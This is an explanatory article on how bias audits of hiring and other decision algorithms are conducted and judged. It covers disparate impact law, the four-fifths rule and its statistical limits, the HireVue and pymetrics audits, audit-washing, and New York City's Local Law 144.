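# Why there is no standard way to judge the quality of algorithmic discrimination audits

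## What a bias audit measures and what makes one good

A bias audit assesses, against stated expectations, whether a system's outcomes or its treatment of people differ between protected groups. The system may screen job applicants, decide on loans or score defendants for a judge. Auditors most often look at race, sex and age. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on how Europe might organise AI audits, also includes socioeconomic status, religion and "intersectional" identities, which combine characteristics such as race and sex. The auditee is the company or agency whose system the auditor examines.

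Some auditees commission an audit to reassure customers, and others because a law requires it. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools. There is no generally accepted framework for conducting an audit or for telling a good one from a poor one. Part of the problem is that people use the word "audit" for two rather different activities.

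Engineers and accountants use "audit" to mean a check against a standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) quotes the engineering body IEEE's definition of a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, standards and specifications. Social scientists and journalists use the word to mean an investigation, often one that the system's owner does not welcome. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as an empirical study of a public algorithmic system for possible problematic behaviour. Bandy screened more than 500 papers and found 62 that qualified, 21 of them about discrimination. These researchers query a system from outside, write programs that pose as users ("sock puppets"), or pay real users to test it. Bandy judged audits of the code itself underexplored. A conformance check needs audit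 criteria, the written requirements the auditor judges the system against, and there is no accepted set for bias. An investigator can work without them, but then every reader has to assess the study's design from scratch.

The auditor's relationship to the organization being audited also matters. *Who Audits the Auditors* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) distinguishes first-party auditors, who work for the organization, second-party auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, who have no contract with it. First-party auditors can examine the training data, talk to the engineers, and stop a product before launch. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. But first-party auditors' reports rarely become public. Third-party auditors can publish freely, but Raji and colleagues point out that they can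 usually examine only a model's outputs, because companies guard models and training data as trade secrets. Second-party auditors get whatever access their contract gives them, often along with a nondisclosure agreement. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds many examples of problems with audits in other industries: organizations select and pay their own auditors, auditors struggle to get access, performance standards are vague, and the audited organization can decide whether to disclose the findings.

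### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Most bias auditors in the United States take their definition of discrimination from employment law, which recognizes two kinds. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one protected group more than another without sufficient justification.

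Disparate impact is the newer of the two. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employer had required a high-school education or a passing score on a standard intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal job discrimination law. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

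The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps a case now follows. The complainant first shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

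A typical bias auditor compares outcomes between groups. This comparison is evidence for only the first of the three steps in a disparate impact case, so an unequal result does not establish unlawful discrimination. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, emphasizes job-relatedness. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, holds that the question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An auditor cannot answer that question without looking at job performance.

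A model can discriminate even when its results are equal across groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the two biases cancel and the selection rates match. To detect this, Ferrara proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then training a second model to predict people's group from those contributions alone. If it predicts better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. In a paired test, an older and simpler way to look for disparate treatment, the auditor submits cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the results.

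### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, which is 0.5 for the men and 0.4 for the women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

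That ratio is exactly at the threshold that federal agencies set in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this four-fifths rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold.

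The same passage contains some hedges, and they deserve more attention than they usually get. A smaller difference may count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger one may not, if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The reason is sampling error. Imagine that the tool has no preference at all and that every applicant, man or woman, has a 45% chance of advancing. Luck will still open a gap between the two selection rates, and the typical size of that gap is the standard error:

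$$\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.070$$

The actual gap of 0.10 is about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, roughly 15% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the standard error falls to 0.022 and the gap is about 4.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries.

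Two more made-up cases show how far the ratio and the statistics can drift apart. (By convention, statisticians start to take a gap seriously at about two standard errors.)

| Applicants in each group | Men and women who advance | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 50 and 40 | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 500 and 400 | 0.80 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 and 49,500 | 0.99 | 2.2 |

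With ten applicants in each group, the tool fails the four-fifths rule badly, but a sample that small is very weak evidence. A gap of half a percentage point is statistically significant when each group has 100,000 applicants, though few people would call it a barrier to women. A significance test therefore cannot simply replace the ratio, and readers need both results along with the underlying counts.

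Small samples also hide real discrimination. Suppose the tool would advance 50% of men and 40% of women in the long run. An auditor who has 100 of each, and reports a gap only when it reaches two standard errors, will detect this one about three times in ten. With 1,000 of each, the auditor will almost always detect it. Ferrara argues that the usual practice of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and missed detections in large ones. Ferrara also proposes that auditors state the smallest disparity they could have detected in a group of a given size. Below some size there is a "no-power zone", where the data could not have provided evidence against the tool, however it treated applicants. Auditors who split applicants by race, sex and age at once quickly end up with groups this small.

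Raghavan and Kim (2026) raise a different concern, about developers who adopt courts' statistical tests as fairness metrics. Courts apply these tests to a practice already in use, to decide whether it warrants further scrutiny, whereas developers use them in advance, as a target that shapes the model. A developer can adjust a model until its ratio on last year's applicants reaches 0.81 without anyone asking whether the model measures anything the job requires.

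The rule's standing is now in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) had discussed how existing Title VII requirements may apply to AI selection tools. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It objects that they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. It relies mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In that case, New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for its fear. An auditee that finds a low impact ratio and corrects its tool by race may also risk liability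 for disparate treatment.

The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) notes that the opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling. The opinion also allows statistics as one piece of evidence for inferring intent. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission is going to the White House for review. Disparate impact remains in the statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, but employers would lose the accepted method for defending a test. The guidelines list between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether a selection procedure is valid. The Office of Legal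 Counsel considers this wildly excessive, but the list is about as close as this area of law comes to a written standard of evidence.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates measure how many people a tool advances, but not whether those people are qualified. An auditor who knows which applicants were qualified can also compute the true positive rate (the share of qualified people the tool advances), the false positive rate (the share of unqualified people it advances), and precision (the share of those it advances who are qualified). A short calculation shows that these measures cannot, in general, all be equal across groups, even though it seems reasonable to want that.

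Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified; these shares are the base rates. The tool's precision and true positive rate are both 0.8 in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and advanced | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified | 500 | 800 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
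| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to advance as an unqualified member of group B. The impact ratio is 0.4, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the tool is equally precise and equally good at identifying qualified people in both groups.

Nothing here depends on the particular numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *p* the precision and *t* the true positive rate, then

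$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-p}{p} \times t$$

If precision and the true positive rate are equal between groups but the share of qualified people differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never advances an unqualified person or never advances a qualified one. The developer can choose which of these measures differs between groups but can't make them all equal. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20% without changing its true positive rate, the tool must advance 160 unqualified people along with the 160 qualified ones, which lowers precision in group B to 0.5. To match group A's selection rate, it must advance 500 people from group B, which has only 200 qualified members, so precision there can't exceed 0.4.

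Which measure an audit should use depends on how the decision affects people. A false positive in hiring gives someone an interview they did not merit, while one in court may lead a judge to detain a defendant for no good reason. The base rates may also be unreliable, since "qualified" usually means that a manager once gave the person a good rating, and that manager may have been biased. An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice on partly ethical grounds.

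The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a score from the company Northpointe that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores and later arrests and reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black people as high-risk more often than white people. Northpointe replied, using the same data, that the tool was fair because defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. ProPublica was comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe was comparing something close to precision. Recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants, so both could be right about the numbers and still disagree about whether the tool was fair.

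### Audit quality

Accountants have argued for decades about what makes an audit good. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) gives the classic definition of quality as the probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This is the chance of discovering a breach multiplied by the chance of reporting it once discovered. Discovery depends mostly on competence and access, and reporting on independence. The auditor above, with 100 applicants of each sex, had about a 30% chance of discovering a real gap in selection rates. If that auditor has a 50% chance of reporting a finding the client dislikes, the audit's quality in DeAngelo's sense is about 15%.

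In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng present this definition alongside a competing one from DeFond and Zhang (2014), "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". Christensen, Glover and colleagues (2016) asked auditors and investors for their own definitions and found that investors care more about what goes into an audit than auditors do. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) still see little agreement in *The State of Audit Quality*, so bias auditors have no settled definition to borrow from financial auditing.

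Financial auditing has some features that bias auditing lacks. Accounting standards more or less define a breach, whereas two competent bias auditors can disagree about whether an impact ratio of 0.4 counts as one. Companies sometimes have to restate their accounts, a public sign that the auditor probably missed something. And a US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sends experienced former auditors to review individual audits. Aobdia values these inspections because they separate the auditor's work from the state of the client's books. That separation is hard to make with a bias audit, because a reader who sees only a clean result cannot tell whether the tool is fair or the audit was weak.

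For bias audits, then, DeAngelo's definition needs an addition. Audit quality is how likely an audit is to find discrimination that is present, to report it truthfully, and to let others check the finding. Nobody can observe that likelihood directly, so a reader has to judge it from eight aspects of the audit:

- Scope: which product, version, use and groups the auditor examined, and what the auditor left out.
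- Data: where the records came from, how many there were in each group, and how the auditor knew anyone's race or sex. If nobody recorded it, the auditor may have resorted to demographic inference, which means estimating it from a name or address, with errors of its own.
- Measure: which comparison the auditor made, why that one, and with what margin of error.
- Access: whether the auditor saw only outputs, or also the code, the training data and the people who built the system.
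- Independence: who chose the auditor, who paid, and who could alter or block the report.
- Conclusion: whether the auditor reached a verdict against audit criteria or only printed figures. The hiring-test company HackerRank obtained an assurance opinion, an auditor's formal statement that a claim does or does not meet such criteria.
- Checkability: whether an outsider has enough of the method and data to repeat the work or find a mistake in it.
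- Consequence: what the auditee had to do about the findings.

These qualities do not add up to a score, and strengthening one often weakens another. An uninvited journalist may be very independent and produce an audit that others can easily check, yet have almost no access to the system. An audit that is weak on most of these qualities can still be useful to the audited organization as publicity. Using a weak audit to give a system credibility it has not earned is called audit-washing.

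### What auditors said in 2022

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini studied who was doing this work and how. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures, then sent a survey to contacts at every organisation and received 152 answers. Of the respondents, 90 were in the United States and only 56 had taken part in an audit themselves. Many of those who had not were researchers and advocates. The study describes the field before New York's law took effect, and most of its participants wanted more auditing.

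There was not much common practice to find. Just 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. More than three-quarters assessed accuracy and fairness statistics, but only about half checked whether people whom the system harmed had any way to report it. Some 65% said that they did intersectional analysis, a figure the researchers could not verify, because so few auditors showed their work: of 43 whom they asked for a link, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several blamed client confidentiality. Yet the auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field were people who publish. (Two of the scan's three authors were among them.)

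Most respondents agreed that the law should require audits (95%) and some disclosure of the results (82%), but they disagreed about how far each requirement should go. For audits, 53% wanted a mandate only for high-stakes systems, while 42% wanted one for every AI system. For disclosure, 42% wanted the full code, method and outcomes, while 39% wanted only the key metrics. Formal accreditation of auditors was among the least popular proposals, and 75 people ranked it last.

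Respondents also disagreed about what an auditor needs to see. Overall, 74% rejected the idea that bias audits should look at disparate outcomes and ignore the code and methodology behind the system. Only 38% of uninvited auditors rejected it, perhaps because they seldom get to see the code. The figure was 33% among internal auditors, who do see the code, which is harder to explain. Each of these two groups had only about a dozen people, so the percentages should be treated with caution.

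The auditors complained most about auditees. Many companies refused to be audited. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit firm Parity, reported that legal teams often think they are safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. When an audit went ahead, 65% of auditors had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

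Opinion was almost evenly divided on whether the law should define an audit, with 47% wanting an explicit definition and 53% wanting standards and guidelines without one. O'Sullivan feared that requiring audits without defining them would bring a rush of disingenuous firms into the business. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA audits algorithms for paying clients, feared that lawmakers would define the term too early and too narrowly.

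## HireVue and pymetrics, audited at their own request

In 2020 two American companies that sell hiring software, HireVue and pymetrics, each paid outsiders to audit a product for bias, although no law required them to. HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University, where four computer scientists did the work. Both products passed, but the auditors used such different methods that the two results mean different things.

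### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue's customers ask job applicants to record answers to interview questions on a webcam, and sometimes to play short psychological games. HireVue's software can then score the applicants. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that about 20% of customers used this scoring, while the others had people watch the videos. The scoring had made HireVue notorious because it depended partly on how an applicant's face moved. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, an executive had said that facial analysis made up 10% to 30% of a score, a member of a company advisory board had resigned, and a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

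ORCAA did the audit in April and May 2020 and wrote it up in eight pages that December. Its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. The software scored each candidate on eight competencies, including adaptability and problem solving. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not examine the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict an outcome a particular employer cares about, such as sales. It also warned that the use it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". It had encouraged HireVue to pick a hard case because it thought more could be learned from one.

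ORCAA's method starts with consulting people rather than analysing data. After reading HireVue's documentation, the auditors asked everyone with a stake in the assessment, "How could this fail, and what would that mean for you?" These stakeholders included HireVue's data scientists, psychologists and lawyers, a customer, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. The auditors then drew up a grid of stakeholders and their concerns, which ORCAA calls an Ethical Matrix, and discussed with HireVue which concerns would be fatal if they came true. Each of those concerns got a list of tasks.

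The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides, shows how an auditor can turn such a matrix into measures and targets. The auditor picks a group and an outcome and measures the difference between that group and others. If the difference is small, the auditor concludes the outcome is fair. If it is big, the parties negotiate over whether some valid factor explains it, adjust for that factor and measure again. A big difference that no valid factor explains is considered unfair. Targets can be absolute or relative, and they can change over time. The result depends almost entirely on what counts as "big" and "valid", and the slides leave both to a further process.

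HireVue set its own measures and targets before ORCAA arrived. It calculated impact ratios by sex, race, ethnicity and age, and tested whether each gap was statistically significant. It would not release an assessment that failed on both counts. If the evidence was mixed, it advised employers not to use the assessment to disqualify anyone. It considered a ratio above 0.8 acceptable if the sample had at least 400 people, with at least 50 in each group.

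That minimum is rather low. Suppose 350 men and 50 women take an assessment that would, in the long run, pass 50% of men and 37.5% of women. The true impact ratio is 0.75, but the measured ratio would exceed 0.8 by chance more than a third of the time. ORCAA describes HireVue's tests but doesn't give any of the ratios HireVue obtained.

The conversations did turn up problems that an impact ratio could have missed. About 5% of videos had too little content for the software to score, so HireVue sent them to a human reviewer. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnic group, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue started scoring short answers by algorithm, and the gap in human review rates closed, but ORCAA does not report how those candidates then scored. HireVue also found suggestive evidence that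 some groups were more likely to give up partway through. It had compared native with non-native English speakers, but had not yet looked at regional accents.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It took HireVue's word for which fixes the company had made.

### The announcement and the argument over it

In a January 2021 press release, HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA's conclusion and called the audited product "a representative use case". It left out ORCAA's warning to the contrary and ORCAA's statement that the audit was not comprehensive. HireVue also announced that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments. It had made that decision separately in early 2020, but a reader could easily have credited the audit.

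VentureBeat found that readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could compare the release with the report. By April 2022, HireVue offered the report as a download on its website, according to HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022).

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit to get good press. Liz O'Sullivan, then at the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that HireVue had turned a very thoughtful analysis into marketing and was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field". Unlike O'Sullivan, Engler also criticises the audit itself. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, he objects that ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents, did not analyse the data independently and did not test the models.

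Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, denied misrepresenting anything and said he was proud of the outcome. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told The Markup that the release had specified which scenario ORCAA audited, and that ORCAA itself had asked for a single use case. She told HR Brew that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access and had supplied every analysis it requested. O'Neil said she could not comment. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that any problems with the release had to do with the lack of legal standards.

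If Zuloaga is right, ORCAA chose not to look at the code or the training data, whereas critics had assumed that HireVue limited the audit. ORCAA's choice would also be worrying, because no standard required an auditor to ask for more.

### Northeastern's audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics builds a separate model for each job it screens for. Typically, 50 to 100 of the employer's high performers in that job play twelve games derived from psychology experiments. The model identifies how their play differs from a comparison group's, and scores applicants by how closely they resemble the high performers. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate set of past players, usually more than 10,000, who chose to report their sex and race. If an impact ratio falls below 0.8, pymetrics has to find another model.

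In the summer of 2020, the Northeastern team checked what pymetrics had told its clients, as Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The team had five questions.

| Question | What the team did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as pymetrics describes? | Read the source code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
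| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Read the code and examined the training data | No, nor any obvious stand-in such as a zip code |
| Could bad data from a client get a biased model past the check? | Tried to do it with manipulated data | No, every route through the code led to the check |
| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | Studied how staff review models | The software would not stop it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer make it unlikely |
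| Could the way pymetrics prepares its data make the check misleading? | Filled in missing data by other methods and repeated the check | Not enough to matter |

The last test examined how pymetrics handles skipped games. Pymetrics fills each gap with the median value for all players, which can skew results if groups skip at different rates or play differently. Several racial groups did differ in how much data was missing, and by one statistical test men and women differed on 30 of the 64 features that pymetrics recorded. The team filled the gaps by several other methods and recalculated the impact ratios for one real model. The model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, a range that includes the 50th and 70th percentiles pymetrics normally used. But clients could set their own cut-offs, and an employer who wanted only the top 10% would be outside the range for which the team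 reports a pass.

Wilson and colleagues describe the team's access to pymetrics as extraordinary. The team spent a day with staff and received internal manuals, source code, and eight notebooks, the working documents in which the company's data scientists build a model. One notebook was blank, six came from recent clients, and one came with all the data behind it. Afterwards the team watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the process matched what they had examined.

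The contract, signed in March 2020, also set limits. The team agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the impact ratio or the racial and sex categories, and not to test combinations such as Black women. Wilson and colleagues explain that pymetrics was interested in combinations but saw a legal risk: it might have to choose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise. (Harver, which later bought pymetrics, published a summary of an audit by the firm BABL AI that does cover them, and Harver reports nearly equal chances of advancing.)

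In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho object that pymetrics was able to help frame the questions, and that this compromised the audit's independence. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, who conducted the audit, state in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* that they did not tell the company which specific questions they would investigate or how. The critics still have a point, because pymetrics did know what the audit would exclude, and the exclusions included some of the hardest questions about a bias audit, such as which measure to use.

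The team could not directly check whether the past players in pymetrics' test set resembled the people who would apply for a given job. Over 75% of players answered the survey on sex and race, but those who declined might differ from the rest. For reassurance, the team relied on the company's own study of about 40,000 people. Pymetrics also said that it retested models on real applicants after release and withdrew any that failed, but the team did not audit this process.

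The auditors worried that taking money from pymetrics would make them look biased, but also that a free audit would set a precedent only people with other income could follow. They agreed on a research contract under which pymetrics paid the university in full before seeing any findings. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* puts the contract and budget online, along with his agreement not to work for a competitor. The nondisclosure terms covered only code, data and internal manuals. The auditors could publish everything else, including a finding that pymetrics had failed, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem they found. Pymetrics could review drafts, but the auditors had final control over them.

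The posted report omits a section at the company's request. Four of the academic paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. Wilson and colleagues state that these co-authors did not alter the audit's methods or results.

Neither audit answered Burrows's question, whether the tool measures what the job requires. ORCAA considered only whether HireVue's software reproduced the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel "entirely qualified" to judge the games because he is not a cognitive scientist. Frida Polli, pymetrics' chief executive, answered that a validation study was under review for publication. HireVue (2020) had commissioned a second audit, by Landers Workforce Science, on the psychology of its assessments. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes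 that auditors also examine the assumptions that justify using a hiring tool at all.

### What each level of access can establish

The skipped games show why access matters. An outsider who could only submit sets of games to the software and see who gets recommended might, with enough attempts, notice that skipping a game hurts some players more than others, but would not know why. Finding no problem would tell the outsider only about the cases they had tried.

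An auditor who could read documents and question staff, as ORCAA could, would learn that pymetrics replaces missing values with the median, but would have to rely on pymetrics to say whether that was fair. An auditor needs both the code and the data to fill in the missing values another way and compare the results.

Auditors with access to the code still need interviews. ORCAA heard about people who refuse to take an assessment, and they may not appear in the data. The Northeastern team spoke to pymetrics staff but report no interviews with applicants. Neither auditor could establish what employers did with the scores. Pymetrics' clients could add other filters, such as a résumé screen, which would not appear in the vendor's code.

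Engler proposes a standard that would give auditors unrestricted access to whatever combination of data, code and trained models they need to evaluate the system directly. He writes in Brookings that the HireVue audit might count only as a case study or a review under such a standard. He also advises auditors not to assume good faith, because an auditee may influence what a remote auditor sees. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that they did assume good faith, though they used the live demonstration as a partial check.

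### Audit-washing and the case for outside auditors

Goodman and Trehu, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, argue that a poor audit can be worse than none because it can excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce. They attribute this mainly to a lack of standards. HireVue is one of their examples. Another is Google, which submitted a privacy assessment suggesting perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against several of its services. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, while a proper audit, in their view, uses an external standard. The pymetrics audit falls between the two because the four-fifths rule came from federal agencies, but the team tested the company's interpretation of it.

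The charge of audit-washing applies more to HireVue's press release than to ORCAA's report, which states its limits clearly and led to at least some changes. But ORCAA wrote the sentence that HireVue quoted, and HireVue was always likely to publicize such a broad verdict from a narrow audit.

*Outsider Oversight* contains the best-developed proposal for preventing this. If the auditee chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may see, the audit may be hard to distinguish from an internal one. Raji and her co-authors would prefer that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. They also want an oversight board, modelled on the one for US financial auditors, that could discipline auditors, make them rotate between clients and forbid them to sell the same clients other services. They note that New York's proposal for hiring tools called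 for an "independent auditor" without specifying who would choose one.

Their evidence comes from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial by Duflo and colleagues, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. In a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors went easier on places they had inspected before. This last finding is somewhat relevant to HireVue, which promised in a press release that it and ORCAA would "continue to collaborate".

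The two hiring audits are weaker evidence that an auditor's independence matters. Engler points out that the more thorough one came from academics with other sources of income, and the less thorough one from a firm that depended on its clients. But pymetrics also chose and paid the academics, so a good contract can evidently achieve a lot. Independence also doesn't guarantee that a company will act on an audit. Goodman and Trehu describe an independent and scathing civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned. Facebook promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all of them.

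There are also practical objections to outside auditors. A central fund changes who pays the auditor but doesn't make the audit cheaper, and regulators have few people to do the work themselves. A 2022 bill in Congress would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts to help.

Companies also worry about confidentiality. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the audit firm Parity, told VentureBeat that it would be unfair to make companies, especially startups, share all their data and models. The pymetrics contract offers one solution, since it kept the code secret but let the auditors publish their conclusions. A company might be less comfortable with this arrangement if it had not chosen the auditor. Many companies would prefer not to be audited. O'Neil told The Markup that she lost work most often because lawyers would rather not know what an audit would find. Outside auditors would therefore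 need legal authority to audit these companies.

Expertise may be the hardest to supply. In 2021 Chowdhury counted only 10 to 20 reputable firms in the field. *Outsider Oversight* acknowledges that rotating auditors means losing some of the understanding an auditor gains from knowing a company for years. A regulator who assigns auditors also needs a way to tell which are competent. Ryan Carrier, who runs the certification body ForHumanity, told HR Brew that without independent standards and certified practitioners, reports like HireVue's and pymetrics' were "a consulting gig" rather than audits.

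## New York City's published bias audits, 2023 to 2024

HireVue and pymetrics paid for their audits voluntarily. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of the automated tools that employers use to screen people for jobs in the city. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. As a result, dozens of public audits now follow the same instructions.

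The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor must test for disparate impact on the sex, race and ethnicity categories that employers report to the EEOC. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection later specified the calculations in rules that it revised twice after public comments. These rules disqualify auditors who helped build or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The employer or the vendor can still choose the auditor, and the department does not approve auditors.

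### What the auditor calculates

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and then its impact ratio. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. The auditor then calculates the impact ratio using scoring rates instead of selection rates. If a tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type.

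The auditor does all this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. There are seven racial and ethnic categories, so the combined table has 14 groups. The department published a made-up example with 2,571 applicants, which includes these four groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian men | 321 | 167 | 52.0% | 0.997 |
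| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Of the 14 groups, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. That group has just 17 people, and if the tool had selected one more of them, its ratio would have been 0.90.

The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These 17 women make up well under 2% of the data, so an auditor could remove the only low ratio in the table. The auditor would still have to justify the omission and print the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio.

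A percentage is an odd way to decide which groups are too small to measure. In a sample of 100,000 people, a group just under the 2% cutoff has nearly 2,000 members, which is plenty to measure. The department's other example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", has only 168 applicants, so a group of four is above the cutoff. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. Their 75% ties for the highest scoring rate in the table, which is the rate used to judge the other groups. Three of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, so their ratio is 0.33.

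Dividing by the highest rate also creates false alarms, because with many small groups the highest rate is partly due to luck. If a tool selects people by coin toss from 14 groups of 12, about two times in three at least one group will have nine or more people selected. Every group with seven or fewer selected then has an impact ratio below 0.8, although the tool treats everyone alike.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), two auditors at the firm Eticas.ai call for an end to the 2% option. They point out that Native American men and women each make up about 0.1% of the city's population, and Pacific Islander men and women about 0.02% each. Even people of two or more races, who are 3.4% of the population, fall below 2% once the auditor splits them by sex. The option therefore tends to remove the same groups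 from every audit. But publishing a ratio for only three Pacific Islander applicants is not useful either. A minimum number of people would work better than a minimum percentage, and a margin of error would be better still.

Neither Local Law 144 nor its rules set a minimum impact ratio. According to the department's FAQ, the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.33 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, but it would still have to obey federal, state and city discrimination law, which other agencies enforce.

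### Historical, test and pooled data

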